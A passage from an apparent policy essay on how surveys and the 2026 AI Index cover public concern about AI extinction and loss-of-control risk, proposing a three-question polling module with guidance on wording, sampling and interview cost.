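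In these figures, similar shares of people are concerned about present harms and catastrophic risks, which is evidence against the idea that people care only about present harms. The figures are also consistent with the low priority people give AI when they rank it against other problems. In Seismic's survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A low result in a ranking or a message test doesn't justify leaving out questions about concern.

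### What reaches readers of the AI Index

Pollsters' choices about what to ask also shape the publications that compile their results. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI's yearly compilation of data on AI, has a chapter on public opinion in more than 30 countries. The chapter draws on six main sources: the AI Monitor, Pew, the Melbourne–KPMG study, LEAP, Elon University's survey, and a survey of the 50 American states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project. The chapter reports no results on human extinction, loss of control or a pause in development.

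The Stanford HAI chapter's ten highlights cover benefits and nervousness, expected changes in daily life, use at work, disagreements between experts and the public, jobs, AI companions, and trust in regulation. Two items about large changes come closest to catastrophe. One, from LEAP, is the chance of what Stanford HAI calls a "transformative technological event" by 2040, which experts put 30 points higher than the public did. This item measures the size of the change, not whether it would be good, since a cure for most diseases could transform society as much as a disaster could. The other, from Elon University's survey, is about people's ability to act independently, which is closer to a worry about dependence on AI than to a fear that nobody can switch it off.

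Pollsters are only partly responsible for the omission. The chapter uses surveys from 2024 to 2026, and at least two multi-country surveys from those years included relevant questions. Ipsos asked about a rogue program in late 2024, and YouGov asked about causes of extinction in August 2025. Stanford HAI had its own reasons for choosing other sources, perhaps their size or longer series. A question about catastrophe therefore reaches the Index's readers only if a pollster asks it and the editors then choose it.

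The chapter needlessly charts the results of Google's question asking people to choose between innovation and regulation twice. The first chart is in the section on jobs, beside text about a different question, whether AI will create or eliminate jobs. A reader who skims the charts will see twice that 58% of people put advances in science and medicine ahead of protecting industries, but won't see how the same public answers when the alternative is slower, safer technology.

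The sources behind the chapter don't include a question about catastrophic AI risk. The lack of findings about extinction is therefore not evidence that the public isn't worried about it, and the 52% who are nervous about AI products can't be assumed to fear a catastrophe.

### A module of three questions

A pollster could fill the gap by adding a short block of questions to the end of an existing survey. The draft below has one question each on likelihood, worry and policy, because people answered these differently in earlier polls.

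| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | In the next 50 years, what is the chance that each of these will cause human extinction, so that nobody is left alive? (a) AI; (b) nuclear war; (c) an asteroid strike | Less than 1 in 100; 1 to 10 in 100; 11 to 50 in 100; more than 50 in 100; don't know |
| Worry | How worried are you, if at all, that AI will cause human extinction? | Not at all; slightly; fairly; very; don't know |
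| Policy | What should governments do about AI systems much more capable than today's? | Let companies develop them freely, even if some dangers go unchecked; allow them only after independent safety tests, even if progress is slower; pause development until experts agree it is safe, even if new medicines arrive years later; ban them for good, even if people lose the benefits; don't know |

The module needs an introduction that defines AI by its everyday uses, with examples from the respondent's country, as Gallup does. The introduction should add that the questions cover more capable systems that companies may build in future. Interviewers would skip the module for people who have never heard of AI and record how many there were. Putting the module last keeps it from influencing answers to older questions, so those answers stay comparable with the pollster's earlier surveys.

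The likelihood question has a time limit because people may otherwise imagine anything from next year to the distant future. Fifty years is long enough for the technology to change and short enough for many respondents to picture their children's lives. The answer options use numbers because people interpret phrases such as "somewhat likely" differently. Some people find chances hard to judge, so an interviewer could show them a card with 100 dots in person and colour in one, ten or 50.

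The asteroid gives a baseline for people who choose high numbers for everything, as it does in Ipsos' predictions survey, and nuclear war gives a familiar danger to compare with the answers on AI. The three causes should appear in random order because people may judge the other two against whichever comes first.

The second question uses "worried" because "concerned" is ambiguous. Everyone should answer it, including people who put the risk from AI at less than one chance in 100, because some of them may still be worried. Researchers can then compare each person's two answers to see how much worry comes from a high estimate of the risk and how much from the thought of the outcome.

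The policy question includes a middle position because many people want AI to develop more slowly without stopping. Each answer includes a drawback. The pollster should list the four policies from least to most restrictive for half the sample and from most to least restrictive for the other half. The published results should include a table of policy choices by respondents' estimates of extinction risk. If people who see almost no chance of extinction support a pause as much as everyone else, fear of extinction probably isn't the reason for that support.

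Loss of control needs its own version of the questions. A random half of respondents in each country could answer the first two questions about "people permanently losing the ability to correct AI systems or switch them off" instead of extinction from AI, with the asteroid and nuclear items unchanged. Splitting a national sample of 1,000 raises the margin of error for a share near 50% from 3.1 to 4.4 points, assuming simple random sampling. Two countries would then have to differ by about 6.2 points (4.4 × √2) before chance became an unlikely explanation. A pollster who can afford only 500 interviews in some countries should use only one version.

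The wording would need testing before use. Gallup's 48 interviews in four countries are a realistic model for this testing, and they led Gallup to drop a question that had seemed straightforward. Interviewers could ask people what they pictured when they heard "extinction", whether they understood the numbers, and whether any answer seemed silly to choose. Translators would have to settle on one meaning of "extinction" in each language and publish it with the results.

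The module asks for five judgements, counting the three causes separately. At 15 seconds per judgement, the module would add 75 seconds to each interview, or about 480 hours across a survey the size of the 2025 AI Monitor. In the Google survey, Ipsos could make room by showing each respondent a random nine of the 14 ways of using AI instead of all 14. Ipsos would lose some precision on subjects such as meal planning and homework, and would have to repeat the new questions unchanged for several years to measure a trend.
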